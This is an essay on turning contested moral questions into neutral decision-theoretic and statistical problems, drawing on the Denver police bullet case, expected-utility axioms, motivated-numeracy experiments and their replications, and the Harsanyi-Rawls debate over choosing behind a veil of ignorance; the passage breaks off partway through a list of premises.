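# Turning moral questions into neutral mathematics: what is gained and what is lost

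## How a moral question becomes a mathematical one

Recasting means restating a contested moral question as a problem in decision theory or statistics, without moral words such as "cruel" or "unfair". The people who disagree list the options, score each one on a few scales, combine the scores by a rule and see which option ranks highest. Many of the tools date from the middle of the twentieth century, when mathematicians and economists worked out the conditions under which numbers can represent preferences. People have since applied them to voting, individual rights, the fairness of statistical predictions and the training of AI systems.

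### The Denver bullets

One of the best-known cases began in 1974, when the Denver Police Department decided to replace its conventional round-nosed handgun bullet, arguing that it had too little "stopping effectiveness", meaning that a person hit by it might still shoot back. The chief recommended a hollow-point bullet. Supporters argued that such bullets flatten on impact, so they penetrate less, stop people more reliably and are less likely to ricochet. The American Civil Liberties Union, minority groups and others objected that the hollow-point was the outlawed "dum-dum" bullet under another name and caused far worse injuries. They wanted the city to bar it, and the Denver Public Library holds a proposed *Ordinance to Prohibit the use of hollow-pointed ammunition by Denver Police* (1974). The city held public hearings, and both sides looked for ballistics experts.

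The psychologists Kenneth Hammond and Leonard Adelman reported the case in *Science, Values, and Human Judgment* (1976). Everyone was arguing for or against a particular bullet, and they thought this confused what a police bullet ought to do, a matter of social policy, with what a given bullet does to a body, a matter of ballistics. As Dhami and Mumpower (2018) retell it in *Kenneth R. Hammond's contributions to the study of judgment and decision making*, policymakers had gradually begun to act as unqualified ballistics experts, and ballistics experts as poor policymakers.

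So Hammond and Adelman split the job between the policymakers and ballistics experts. They first drew out what mattered to the policymakers in a bullet, which was stopping effectiveness (the probability that someone hit in the torso could not return fire), the probability of serious injury, and the probability of harm to bystanders. The experts then rated the candidate bullets on those three dimensions.

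According to the ratings, a bullet that stops people better does not have to maim them more. Serious injury and danger to bystanders rose and fell almost together, since both depend heavily on how far the bullet penetrates. Stopping effectiveness depends more on the width of the entry wound, so a bullet could do well on it without doing equally badly on the other two.

Someone still had to decide how much each dimension counted, and the policymakers could not agree. Hammond and Adelman suggested weighting all three equally. In *The robust beauty of improper linear models in decision making* (1979), the psychologist Robyn Dawes reports that the calculation selected a bullet with more stopping effectiveness than the department's standard round, less risk of injury and less threat to bystanders. It was also less likely to injure than the bullet the department had recommended. The City Council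 and the other parties accepted it, and the police put it into service.

The weights mattered only for the choice among eight bullets. Dawes adds in a footnote that only these eight lay on the Pareto frontier. A bullet is on the frontier if no other bullet beats it on stopping effectiveness or harm while at least matching it on the other. Any weighting that gives some weight to both would have picked one of the eight. The move from the old round to the new one needed no weights, because the new one was better on every dimension.

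But the weights mattered a lot there, and that is where Dawes's general case for not worrying about them is weakest. His case rests on prediction studies. In one, graduate students tried to predict the first-year grades of 90 psychology students at the University of Illinois from ten facts about each. Their predictions correlated with the real grades at 0.33 on average. Adding up the ten facts with equal weights gave 0.60, and the best possible weights gave only 0.69. Weights that are roughly right produce nearly the same ranking as perfect ones. In Dawes's example, if X and Y are uncorrelated, the totals X + 2Y and 2X + Y still correlate at 0.80.

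As Dawes notes, the result depends on the scales not being negatively correlated. If X and Y have the same spread and correlate at r, the two totals correlate at (4 + 5r) / (5 + 4r). With r = 0 that is 0.80. With r = −0.5 it falls to 0.50, and with r = −0.8 it is zero, so one total is no guide to the other. Scores for bullets on a Pareto frontier are negatively correlated by definition, since moving along the frontier increases stopping effectiveness only by reducing safety. Also, no later measurement can show what the right weight for an injury was, in the way that a student's grades eventually show whose prediction was good.

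### The steps, and where values enter

Most recastings go through the same seven steps, though people rarely write them all down.

1. Remove the labels. "Dum-dum" and "outlawed" drop out, and "probability of serious injury" comes in. This is already a value judgement, because a label can carry a claim. To call a weapon outlawed is to put it off limits whatever its advantages, and a score for injury has no place for that.
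2. List the options. Denver's list held bullets. No answer about when officers should fire, or whether they should carry guns on a given duty, could come out of it. Whoever draws up the list makes a value judgement about what is open to change.
3. Choose the scales. Here the policymakers' values came in openly, since Hammond and Adelman asked for them. All three scales describe what happens once an officer has shot someone or shot at someone. None covers who gets shot, or how often.
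4. Adopt axioms, meaning conditions that the preferences must meet, such as that any two options can be ranked. These look technical, but each one rules out some moral views.
5. Choose an aggregation rule, a procedure that turns many rankings or scores into one. Denver's was a sum with equal weights. This is the most visible value judgement of the seven.
6. Solve. This is arithmetic or proof, and the only step where values have no business.
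7. Translate the answer back. "This bullet has the highest total" becomes "the police should carry this bullet". The translation needs a further premise, that nothing left out along the way is weighty enough to change the verdict.

The effect of equal weighting depends on how the scales are defined. Two of Denver's three dimensions were nearly the same thing, so giving each dimension a third of the weight gives that pair two-thirds of the total. For example, on scales from 0 to 100 where higher is better, an imaginary bullet P scores 80 for stopping and 30 for each kind of safety, while bullet Q scores 50 for stopping and 55 for each kind of safety. With three equal weights, P averages 46.7 and Q 53.3, so Q wins. If the analyst first merges the two kinds of safety into a single scale and then weights stopping and safety equally, P wins with 55 to Q's 52.5. Equal weighting is also not strictly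 a compromise between the parties. If one side would put 80% of the weight on stopping and the other 10%, the average is 45%, whereas the two procedures give stopping a third and a half.

Dhami and Mumpower summarise a general lesson that Adelman later drew from Denver and similar projects. Policy involves value judgements about what ought to be, factual judgements about what is or will be, and evaluative judgements that combine the two. Policymakers should be responsible for the values and technical experts for the facts, and analysts have methods for modelling and combining both. This division of responsibility suits the third and fifth steps well. It suits the others less well, because the analyst usually strips out the labels, draws up the list and picks the axioms, and was neither elected nor brought in as a ballistics expert.

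Some critics doubt that facts can be separated from values, even when experts supply the facts. Lynn (1986) describes a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences that considered whether a single organisation should do risk assessments for every regulatory agency. Its project director, Lawrence McCray, called it "naive" to assume that matters of science could be segregated from matters of value. The committee found many places where assessors could only infer the risk to human health, and where fact, experience and personal values were hard to separate. Stopping effectiveness is a fair example, because nobody can run the experiment on people, so the number has to come from a model or an expert's judgement. *An Evaluation of Police Handgun Ammunition*, a summary report on research that the US government had commissioned from an Army laboratory in 1973, promises "a model for human incapacitation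 by handgun bullets". Before such a model can produce a number, someone has to decide what counts as incapacitated and how quickly it has to happen.

Mazur (1981), in *Separating Disputes Over Facts from Disputes Over Values*, holds that the two can still be partly separated. For example, judges in a "science court" could hear evidence on whether apple juice is harmful at five gallons per person per year without deciding what to do about it. Mazur also grants that it is intrinsically hard to demonstrate that an effect is absent, and this brings values back in, because somebody has to decide which side must prove its case and how firmly. MacCoun (1998) points out that scientific disputes, unlike trials, usually have no agreed burden of proof, no agreed standard and no final judge. He also thinks many issues that social scientists study are a messy blend of disagreements about the truth and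 conflicts of interest. Denver looks like a favourable case because the experts' ratings were apparently not much in dispute once the questions were narrow enough.

### Preferences, utilities and a theorem

Hammond and Adelman could add up ratings and see whether people liked the result. Turning moral questions into mathematics more generally requires some reason to think that numbers can represent judgements of better and worse. The standard reason is a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in 1947, which starts from plain comparisons between options.

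A preference relation records which options are at least as good as which others. It is complete if, for any two options, at least one is at least as good as the other. It is transitive if, whenever A matches or beats B and B matches or beats C, A also matches or beats C. Completeness allows ties, where each option is at least as good as the other, but rules out incomparability, where neither is. Whether moral options are always comparable is disputed.

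A utility function assigns each option a number, with higher numbers for better options. If only the order matters, the numbers carry little information, since 3, 2, 1 and 300, 2, −50 give the same ranking. They carry more information when the options include lotteries, in which each outcome has some probability. A lottery's expected utility is the sum of its outcomes' utilities, each multiplied by the probability of that outcome.

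Besides completeness and transitivity, the theorem has two more axioms, continuity and independence. Continuity requires that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then some lottery between A and C is exactly as good as B. Independence requires that if A is better than B, then replacing A with B in a lottery between A and C makes the lottery worse, for any C. If someone's preferences among lotteries satisfy all four axioms, there is a utility function for which one lottery is at least as good as another exactly when its expected utility is at least as high. Conversely, anyone who ranks lotteries by expected utility satisfies the axioms.

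None of this determines what anyone should want. A council that cared only about bystanders and one that cared only about officers could both satisfy every axiom. But the axioms do rule out some moral views. Someone might think that no gain in catching suspects could justify any added chance, however small, of wounding a bystander. For that person, no lottery between a clean arrest and a wounded bystander is as good as letting the suspect go, which violates the continuity axiom. The usual reply is that hardly anyone lives this way, since people accept a small chance of a violent death every time they drive somewhere for fun. That is a good reply for risks people take with their own lives, but a weaker one for risks they impose on others.

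An example with invented numbers shows what the utilities mean. Suppose a council compares three outcomes. In A, the police stop a suspect and nobody else is hurt. In B, the suspect gets away and nobody is hurt. In C, a bullet wounds a bystander. The council considers B exactly as good as a lottery with a 90% chance of A and a 10% chance of C. If A has a utility of 1 and C has a utility of 0, then B must have a utility of 0.9. The second column of the table multiplies every utility by 100 and subtracts 90.

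| | First scale | Second scale |
|---|---|---|
| A: suspect stopped, nobody else harmed | 1 | 10 |
| B: suspect escapes, nobody harmed | 0.9 | 0 |
| C: bystander wounded | 0 | −90 |
| Expected utility of policy 1 (80% A, 10% B, 10% C) | 0.89 | −1 |
| Expected utility of policy 2 (50% A, 48% B, 2% C) | 0.932 | 3.2 |

Policy 2 ranks higher on both scales, and the two scales also agree on every other pair of lotteries over these outcomes. Multiplying all utilities by one positive number and adding one constant to all of them is a positive affine transformation, and the theorem determines utilities only up to such a transformation. The ratios between gaps stay the same, so the step from C to B is nine times the step from B to A in either column. Other transformations change how lotteries compare, even when they keep the outcomes in the same order. For example, squaring the first column gives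 1, 0.81 and 0, and on those numbers the council would no longer be indifferent between B and the lottery used to set B's utility.

Policy 1 has a positive score in one column and a negative score in the other, although the policy is the same. The sign means nothing here because the added constant can be chosen freely. That is no longer true in moral problems that depend on whether something is good or bad, not just better or worse than an alternative. The multiplier can also be chosen freely, which causes a problem sooner. Two people's utilities have no common unit, so adding them requires a decision about how to match the scales, and the theorem does not provide one.

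Denver's score is close to being an expected utility. Its three dimensions are probabilities, and if the values of the events simply add up, the value of a bullet is

w₁ × P(stop) − w₂ × P(serious injury) − w₃ × P(bystander harmed),

where each weight is the utility gained or lost when that event happens. Equal weights on the raw probabilities would then mean that harming a bystander is exactly as bad as seriously injuring the person shot, and that either one exactly cancels a successful stop. It is hard to picture a council voting for that in words. Dawes does warn that scales in different units need standardising before anyone weights them equally, which means measuring each score by how widely the candidates spread out on that scale. Standardising gets rid of the awkward sentence but makes the moral exchange rate depend on which bullets happened to be in the test. Add one exceptionally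 damaging bullet to the list, and the injury scale stretches, so that every difference in injury between the other bullets counts for less.

### What recasting is supposed to achieve

People who favour recasting a moral question as a mathematical one claim that it makes the parties less defensive and the question clearer. Either effect can occur without the other, since people may calmly discuss a muddled question or get angry about one that is precisely stated.

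The Denver case is encouraging about defensiveness, because a loud public fight ended with a bullet that the parties accepted. Dawes tells a similar story on a smaller scale. In 1970 he suggested that a fellowship committee at the University of Oregon use a point system to share out cuts in federal fellowships, and was told that "you can't systemize human judgment". Six months later the committee adopted such a system, having realised that cutting fellowships by intuition was politically and ethically impossible. Neither story isolates the cause. The parties in Denver got neutral scales and a division of labour, but they also got a better bullet, which they might have accepted from anyone who found it. There was no comparison case in which people were offered the same bullet in the old vocabulary. Experiments that vary the wording and keep the offer fixed would be needed to separate the two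 effects.

The case gives firmer support to the claim about clarity. Separating the scales exposed the mistaken belief that stopping and maiming go together. Either side could have checked this, but the quarrel over particular bullets had hidden it. Separating the scales also cut the field to eight candidates and showed that the remaining disagreement was about weights.

The main worry is that the answer may be to a different question from the one people asked. The objectors in Denver wanted the city to bar a kind of bullet that they regarded as already outlawed. They got the bullet with the best total on three scales. If they objected mainly to how badly people get hurt, the new question included theirs and they had good reason to be satisfied. If they thought that some weapons should never be used on a city's own residents, or if they were really concerned about whom the police were shooting,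 the calculation did not address their objection, and their acceptance of the new bullet is not evidence that it did.

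## Whether neutral wording makes people reason less defensively

Psychologists have run experiments that keep a problem fixed and change only its labels, a test the Denver case did not include. Most of these experiments give people a small table of numbers about either a contested policy or something dull like a skin cream, and check whether people read the dull version more accurately.

In *Politics is the Mind-Killer* (2007), Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about rationality and artificial intelligence, urges anyone making a point about science or rationality to avoid examples from current politics. If the point is itself political, he suggests using Louis XVI and the French Revolution. He criticises a stock puzzle about conflicting rules from artificial intelligence: Quakers are pacifists, Republicans are not, and Richard Nixon was both a Quaker and a Republican, so was he a pacifist? Yudkowsky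 thinks the choice of Nixon distracts readers from the logic and makes Republicans feel unwelcome. He argues that once people know which side they are on, they treat arguments as soldiers, and criticising a bad argument for their own side feels like betraying an ally.

Yudkowsky attributes this to evolution, saying that losing a political argument could once get a person killed. The essay gives no evidence for that, but its advice does not depend on it. The advice is to learn to reason on uncharged examples and then apply the skill to politics. This assumes less than recasting, which requires the answer to the uncharged version to count as an answer to the charged one.

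*Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government* (Kahan, Peters and colleagues, 2017) offers a more developed theory of why people reason badly about charged topics. A few factual claims, such as whether gun control reduces crime, have become signs of membership in a political group. One person's opinion about gun control has no effect on the crime rate, but someone who holds an opinion their group rejects can lose friends, trust and even work. Each person therefore benefits from reading the evidence in the group's favour, although everyone is worse off when everyone does it. Kahan and colleagues call this identity-protective cognition. They stress that it is rare. Americans do not, for example, divide by party over whether antibiotics treat bacterial infections.

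Kahan and colleagues predicted that people who are good with numbers would disagree more about evidence, because they are better able to defend their group's position. On the rival theory, people disagree because they are bad at interpreting evidence and rely on quick intuition, so those who are good with numbers should disagree less. The prediction by Kahan and colleagues is a problem for anyone who hopes to settle moral disputes with mathematics.

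### One table, two labels

In spring 2013, Kahan and colleagues gave 1,111 American adults a table of invented results. Some participants read that the numbers came from a trial of a new skin-rash cream, and others that they came from a comparison of cities that had and had not banned carrying concealed handguns. The table below is one version of the cream table, with the last column added for this report.

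| | Rash got better | Rash got worse | Share who got better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used the cream | 223 | 75 | 223 / 298 = 74.8% |
| Did not use the cream | 107 | 21 | 107 / 128 = 83.6% |

Participants had to say whether people who used the cream were more likely to get better or worse than people who did not. The share who got better was almost nine percentage points lower among users than among non-users. Two tempting shortcuts suggest that the cream works, because far more users got better than got worse (223 against 75) and more users than non-users got better (223 against 107). These raw counts are misleading because there were more than twice as many users as non-users.

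Other participants saw the same numbers with the two column headings swapped, so the numbers showed that the cream worked. In the gun-control version, the headings were decreases and increases in crime, and swapping them changed which party would welcome the right answer.

Across all versions, 59% of people chose the wrong answer, which is worse than guessing at random. Even in the skin cream version, only 48% of the more numerate half answered correctly, and only the top tenth on the numeracy test reached 75%. In the gun control version, 57% of the top tenth answered correctly.

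Liberals and conservatives read the skin-cream table equally well. On gun control, people were more accurate when the right answer suited their politics than when it didn't. Kahan and colleagues estimated this partisan gap at 25 percentage points for people who got three of the nine numeracy questions right, and at 45 points for people who got seven right.

The gap grew because numerate people used their skill selectively. Numerate conservatives were 21 points more likely than less numerate ones to see that the ban raised crime when the data showed this, and numerate liberals were 32 points more likely than less numerate ones to see that it lowered crime when the data showed that. When the right answer was unwelcome, numeracy helped conservatives by only 3 points and liberals by 11, and neither figure is distinguishable from zero. Kahan and colleagues think that people who liked the answer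 from the shortcut stopped there, while people who disliked it kept working if they could. The philosophers Glüer-Pagin and Spectre argue that this is motivation to reason rather than motivated reasoning, so the effect supports identity-protective cognition less than Kahan supposed.

The experiment therefore supports two claims, that there is a partisan gap and that the gap grows with numeracy, and the first could be true without the second. The evidence for growth was weaker from the start. The estimated increase, from 25 to 45 points, is 20 points, with a margin of error of 16 either way.

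### Which result held up

Later studies have mostly confirmed the partisan gap, but most have not found that it grows with numeracy. The original study became famous for that growth, because it suggested that intelligence makes political bias worse. *A preregistered replication of motivated numeracy* (Persson, Andersson and colleagues, 2021) repeated the experiment with about 3,000 people, using an analysis registered in advance, and found no general tendency for numeracy to increase the bias.

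Kahan and his co-authors had objected that some failed replications used small samples of whoever was available online. A guest post on Kahan's project site, Cultural Cognition's *Key Insight* (2017), also questioned whether one of the failures was a convincing replication. Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023), in *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning*, addressed the objection about samples by using a panel that represents the American population. One of the original authors agreed beforehand that it was representative enough. Each of the 2,355 participants read a table about gun control, health care, illegal immigration, police accountability or taxation.

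People were 9.3 percentage points more likely to answer correctly when the right answer suited their politics. Numeracy helped equally whether the right answer was welcome or unwelcome, so the estimated interaction between numeracy and political fit was almost exactly zero. On gun control, the original topic, the trend ran the other way, with a partisan gap of about 19 points in the less numerate half and 2 points in the more numerate half, although the difference between the halves was not statistically significant.

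Counts of successful and failed replications are a poor guide here, because researchers use "motivated numeracy" to mean both the bias itself and its growth with numeracy. Connor, Sullivan and colleagues (2020), in *Motivated numeracy and active reasoning in a Western European sample*, tested 746 mostly British participants on immigration policy. They report finding the bias, which they call the motivated numeracy effect, but no extra polarisation among the numerate. Stagnaro and colleagues list the same study as a failed replication because the bias did not grow with numeracy.

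More recent work points the same way. McKenna and Dunning (2024) ran three studies with 2,799 people reading gun-control data. In the first two, people were again more accurate when the data suited their politics, but McKenna and Dunning settled on an explanation other than motivated numeracy. In *The role of motivated science reception and numeracy*, Hutmacher, Reichardt and Appel (2021) found less bias among more numerate people reading about mask mandates. Perrin, Cho and colleagues (2025) give their result in their paper's title, *Numerate people are less likely to be biased by regular science reporting*.

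This removes one objection to recasting moral disputes as mathematics, which is that it would favor the partisans who are best at using numbers to defend their side. The larger and more representative studies give little reason to expect that. They also suggest that neutral wording could remove less bias than the original experiment implied, perhaps ten points on average instead of 25 to 45.

The partisan gap also does not appear in every study. In *COVID-19 and Politically Motivated Reasoning*, Maguire, Persson and colleagues (2022) asked 1,500 Americans to read tables about masks, lockdowns, vaccines and the drug hydroxychloroquine. They ran the study in October 2020, just before a presidential election in which all four were campaign topics. Democrats and Republicans read the tables equally well.

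### Neutral labels against easier numbers

A partisan gap on charged topics is only indirect evidence that neutral wording helps. A direct test compares accuracy on the charged and neutral versions. Gustafsson, Lindholm and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming ideology-consistent biases*, ran this test in two experiments, each with about 1,000 British residents. The charged table was about whether German towns that made it easier to open Muslim prayer rooms had seen more or less support for Islamic extremism, and the neutral one was about the skin cream.

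Participants got the neutral version right 63% of the time in the first experiment and 65% in the second, against 54% and 58% for the charged version. Only people who were good with numbers benefited from the neutral wording. They scored 89% on the neutral skin cream problem and 68% on the charged prayer room problem in the first experiment, and 85% and 75% in the second. People who were bad with numbers scored between 40% and 47% on both versions in both experiments. This would make sense if charged wording interrupts a calculation that they could not do anyway. Neutral wording alone may therefore do little to help most of the public.

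Gustafsson and colleagues then showed everyone the same problem again, with help. In the first experiment, the help was a text that worked through the calculation, and it reduced the bias only slightly. In the second, they printed the percentages in the table next to the counts. The results below are for the charged problem in the second experiment and compare people who scored high and low on a scale of right-wing authoritarianism, the measure of ideology.

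| Group and table | Right answer welcome | Right answer unwelcome | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| High scorers, counts only | 64.1% | 31.1% | 33.0 points |
| High scorers, counts and percentages | 64.1% | 62.2% | 1.9 points |
| Low scorers, counts only | 65.8% | 46.9% | 18.9 points |
| Low scorers, counts and percentages | 86.8% | 73.5% | 13.3 points |

No group tried the problem twice without help, so practice may explain part of the improvement. Still, most of the bias among high scorers disappeared even though the problem mentioned prayer rooms and extremism throughout. Gustafsson and colleagues describe a similar result from an earlier experiment by Dieckmann and others. People who read that a gun law would prevent between 500 and 9,000 sexual assaults tended to think that numbers at their preferred end of the range were more likely. This tendency was substantially weaker when a picture showed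 that numbers in the middle were the most likely.

People seem to bend evidence to suit themselves mainly when it takes effort to see what the evidence shows. If so, recasting may work mostly because it makes the evidence easier to understand, and the neutral words may matter little. In Denver, the experts' ratings meant that nobody had to use ballistics reports to work out what each bullet did, and the ratings might have worked even with the old vocabulary.

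Making a problem easier does not always reduce bias, though. Yu and Opfer (2024), in *Cognitive support for political partisans’ understanding of policy data*, showed 1,000 American adults the skin-cream and gun-control numbers either in a table or as shaded lengths on two number lines. Accuracy was 43% with tables and 56% with number lines. The 75% improvement reported in their abstract is in the odds of a correct answer. The number lines helped just as much with skin cream as with gun control, so they improved accuracy without specifically reducing partisan bias.

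The same experiment suggests that a skin cream may not be a neutral topic. Before seeing any data, 57% of the people given the skin-cream problem leaned towards expecting a new cream to make rashes worse, and 38% leaned the other way. Maguire and colleagues found a more extreme case with a table on whether a dry cough was more common with COVID-19 or with flu, which they had chosen because no party has a position on coughs. Whichever answer the numbers supported, 86% of answers were that the cough was more common with COVID-19. Expectations distorted people's reading of that table more than party distorted their reading of any of the political tables.

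So an analyst can remove political labels without removing people's strong expectations. New wording alone would probably not have corrected the mistaken belief in Denver about stopping and maiming.

Someone who has read a lot about gun control may sensibly rely on expectations and suspect one surprising table. But Gustafsson and colleagues point out that participants had to say what the numbers showed, not what they believed about the world, so a wrong answer is an error whatever its cause. Stagnaro and colleagues also measured prior beliefs separately and found that, after accounting for them, political fit still added about 8 points of accuracy. Agreement with a person's prior belief added another 6.

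### When abstraction makes reasoning worse

Recasting usually replaces the content with letters, scales and conditions, which goes further than swapping guns for skin cream. The best-known evidence that this can hurt reasoning comes from a puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason devised in 1966. Four cards show E, K, 4 and 7, and each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. People are asked which cards they must turn over to test the rule that if a card has a vowel on one side, it has an even number on the other. The answer is E and 7, because only a vowel paired with an odd number would break the rule. Most people choose E alone, or E and 4, and in most studies fewer than one in five choose correctly.

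In 1982 Richard Griggs and James Cox gave Florida students a puzzle with the same structure. The cards stood for four people in a bar, one drinking beer, one drinking Coke, one aged 22 and one aged 16, and the rule was that anyone drinking beer must be over 19. Nearly three-quarters of the students correctly chose to check the beer drinker and the 16-year-old, but none of them solved the version with letters and numbers.

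Familiarity alone is not enough to make people reason better. Griggs and Cox also tried a rule about travelling to particular cities by particular means of transport, and it did not help. In 1985 Patricia Cheng and Keith Holyoak tested a rule with no concrete content, which said that anyone who takes a certain action must first satisfy a certain precondition. About 60% of people solved the problem, against about 20% for an arbitrary rule about cards. Rules that grant or withhold permission seem to help because people can look for someone who is breaking them.

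This matters because words like "must" and "may" are among the first that recasting removes. A council could check a rule that officers must give a warning before they shoot by looking at officers who shot and officers who gave no warning. Rewritten as "if event A, then event B," the rule would look more rigorous but might be harder to check. The comparison is imperfect, however, because with the letters people have to find out whether a rule is true, while in the bar they take the rule for granted and look for violators. Some psychologists think that these are different tasks and that the gap in performance between them is weak evidence about the effect of abstraction.

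Research on syllogisms suggests the opposite. The premises that no addictive things are cheap and that some cigarettes are cheap imply that some cigarettes are not addictive, which hardly anyone believes. They do not imply that some addictive things are not cigarettes, although everyone believes that. In 1983 Jonathan Evans, Julie Barston and Paul Pollard asked people to judge whether conclusions like these followed from their premises.

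| | Believable conclusion | Unbelievable conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted when it followed | 89% | 56% |
| Accepted when it did not follow | 71% | 10% |

People were right about 90% of the time when logic and belief agreed, but a little over 40% of the time when they conflicted. Psychologists call this belief bias. Replacing words like "cigarettes" with letters removes the beliefs that cause it.

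The difference between the columns also resembles Kahan's explanation of the gun-control results. People accepted valid arguments 18 percentage points more often than invalid ones when the conclusion was believable, and 46 points more often when it was unbelievable, so they paid much more attention to the logic when they disliked the conclusion. A neutral version removes the temptation to accept a welcome conclusion without checking the argument, but it also removes the suspicion that makes people check the argument for an unwelcome one. In a dispute with two sides, somebody usually dislikes each conclusion, and that person may be the best available critic of the argument for it.

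Whether abstraction helps therefore depends on how the content it removes affected people's reasoning. In the syllogisms, the content gave people an answer they wanted to reach, while in the bar problem it gave them the structure of the problem. The content of a moral question may do both. The word "outlawed" may have made people in Denver hostile to the bullet, but it was also a cue to look for violations.

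### Prices on sacred values

Some people get angrier when a moral question turns into numbers. In *The Psychology of the Unthinkable* (2000), the psychologist Philip Tetlock and colleagues studied what they called taboo trade-offs, in which someone weighs a value that others hold sacred, such as a child's life, against an ordinary one, such as money. Participants read about a hospital director who could spend a million dollars on a liver transplant for a young boy or keep the money for the hospital's other needs. They condemned the director who kept the money. They also thought less of a director who saved the boy after long deliberation than of one who did so at once. When the choice was between two sick children, which Tetlock calls a tragic trade-off, they preferred the director who took a long time to decide.

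Slow and careful weighing, which recasting is meant to encourage, was thus a virtue in one case and an offence in the other, where it treated the question as open. Neutral wording does not remove that offence, and it may make it worse by showing that the analyst sees nothing special about the value. Jeremy Ginges, Scott Atran and colleagues found something similar in 2007 among Israeli settlers and Palestinian refugees. Among those who regarded the disputed land or the right of return as sacred, adding money to a proposed peace deal increased anger and support for violence, while a symbolic concession from the other side reduced both.

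There are good arguments both for and against treating the outrage as defensiveness. The hospital director's budget is finite, and a million dollars spent on one transplant can't be spent on other patients, so refusing to do the sum only hides a trade-off that happens anyway. On that view, recasting the question should help people get past their outrage. But a director's willingness to consider a price is evidence about the director. Patients may reasonably not want a director who would give up one of their lives for enough money, and a clear formula would not reassure them.

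Tetlock's later work suggests that the reaction is less principled than it first appears. *Thinking the unthinkable* (2003) reports that people often go along with a taboo trade-off once someone redescribes it as a tragic choice or a routine one. If the director says that the money would save other children, the outrage fades. This supports the claim that wording affects how calmly people respond, but not the claim that they then reason better, because the new description may be more accurate than the old one or may hide what people objected to. A vague account of "weighing all relevant factors" can calm an audience even if nobody has reasoned about the trade-off.

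### Reading facts and judging values

The table experiments use problems with correct answers. 83.6% is more than 74.8% whatever anyone thinks about guns, so a researcher can count errors and attribute them to bias, which is why Connor and colleagues chose the task. They contrast it with weighing the risks and benefits of a new technology, where two people may reach opposite conclusions without either making a mistake. Most moral disputes are more like the second case.

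The evidence thus bears mainly on the part of a recasting that experts would handle anyway. It gives some reason to expect that neutral, well-presented numbers would help a council see what each bullet does, but it hardly shows whether the council would choose better weights for injury and stopping if nobody mentioned guns. To test that, researchers need a standard other than accuracy, such as consistency. They could give people the same trade-off twice, once with the burden on their own side and once with it on the other side, and see whether neutral wording brings the two answers closer together. Experiments in which people choose a rule without knowing which position they will occupy come nearer to this kind of test.

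Few studies have people solve a neutral version and then show them the original labels. In Kahan's experiment each person saw only one version, so nobody solved the skin cream problem and then saw the same numbers presented as being about guns. Yu and Opfer tested for carry-over, but between formats. People who had already seen the number lines got the table right 50% of the time, against 43% for people who saw the table first. A direct test of recasting would have people solve the neutral version, tell them what it was about, ask whether they stand by their answer, and compare them with people who had the charged version from the beginning. If the first group kept its answers and agreed that the neutral version was a fair translation, neutral wording would have worked as its supporters hope.

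One of Tetlock's experiments from 2000 comes close to testing this. Participants played insurance executives and solved a routine statistical problem, using the risk in different neighbourhoods to set premiums. Some learned only afterwards that the high-risk neighbourhoods were mostly black. Participants strongly committed to racial equality did not treat the earlier calculation as settling the matter, and tried to reaffirm that they were fair-minded. The neutral wording may only have delayed their defensiveness until race was mentioned. They may instead have learned something relevant to the fairness of the premiums that the neutral version had left out.

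## Choosing without knowing who you will be

Neutral wording does little about self-interest. A landlord will recognise a rent law under any name and know what it would cost. In *Cardinal Utility in Welfare Economics and in the Theory of Risk-taking*, the economist John Harsanyi (1953) proposed that people judge as if they did not know who they would be. Someone judging between two societies should ask which they would pick if they had an equal chance of being anyone in it, with that person's circumstances and tastes. They cannot favour their own position because they do not know what it will be. This turns a dispute about fair distribution into a choice between gambles, for which von Neumann and Morgenstern had recently given economists a theory.

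In a society of n people, the chooser has a 1/n chance of being each person. The chooser's expected utility is therefore (u₁ + u₂ + … + uₙ)/n, the society's average utility. If the population is fixed, the society with the highest average also has the highest total. Harsanyi concluded that an impartial and rational person would be a utilitarian, someone who ranks outcomes by the sum of everyone's well-being. Mongin and Pivato (2018), in *Social evaluation under risk and uncertainty*, note that Harsanyi's 1953 paper sketches this argument in only a few lines.

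### Equal odds or no odds

The philosopher John Rawls made a similar device, the veil of ignorance, famous in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). People behind the veil choose the basic principles of their society without knowing their class, talents or religion. Rawls also gave them no probabilities. He argued that they should follow the maximin rule and choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad.

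The two approaches can choose different societies. The table gives invented utilities for three societies, each with three groups of equal size.

| Society | Worst-off group | Middle group | Best-off group | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 49 | 100 | 51 |
| B | 25 | 49 | 64 | 46 |
| C | 36 | 36 | 36 | 36 |

Someone with an equal chance of being anyone picks A. Someone who follows maximin picks C, and would pick C even over a society with utilities of 35, 100 and 100, because maximin compares only the lowest utility in each society.

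According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position*, Rawls thought maximin was rational only when the choosers have little or no basis for estimating probabilities, they care little about gains above the minimum that maximin secures, and the other options include outcomes that nobody could accept. He later wrote that the lack of probabilities plays a minor role. That seems right, because ignorance of the odds does not lead to maximin by itself. Choosers could also follow a "maximax" rule without knowing any probabilities, and they would then choose A because its best outcome is the highest.

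Harsanyi (1975), in *Can the maximin principle serve as a basis for morality?*, replied that maximin leads to absurd decisions. Rawls himself had discussed an example, a choice between a lottery that pays either 0 or n and one that pays either 1/n or 1. If n is 100, someone following maximin picks the second lottery, giving up an unknown chance of 100 to guarantee at least 0.01. Rawls's defenders answer that this is sensible if the chooser needs 0.01 to stay alive.

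A follower of Harsanyi can accept that answer and say that the utilities were wrong. If a 4 in society A means losing something nobody can live without, it should be something like −1,000, which lowers A's average to about −284 and makes A the worse choice. But Rawls thought that we should not risk some losses at any odds. On his view, a person who would risk their freedom of conscience for a chance of extra benefits does not know what it is to have conscientious beliefs. This amounts to rejecting the continuity axiom, under which a small enough risk of the worst outcome is always worth taking for a better outcome. Rejecting it is plausible for a few basic liberties, but much less so for ordinary differences in income.

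Rawls (1974), in *Some Reasons for the Maximin Criterion*, gave reasons for maximin as a standard of fair distribution that do not rely on maximin as a rule for choosing under uncertainty. He insisted that the standard and the rule are "two very different things". Harsanyi's equal odds can also express a moral premise, that everyone counts the same, rather than a guess about something unknown.

### Adding up without a veil

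Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, gave another argument for adding up utilities, and this one needs no veil. His aggregation theorem, in a modern form, has three premises:

1. For each person, the ranking of lotteries by how good they are for that person satisfies the axioms of expected utility.
2. The moral ranking of lotteries, by how good they are overall, satisfies the same axioms.
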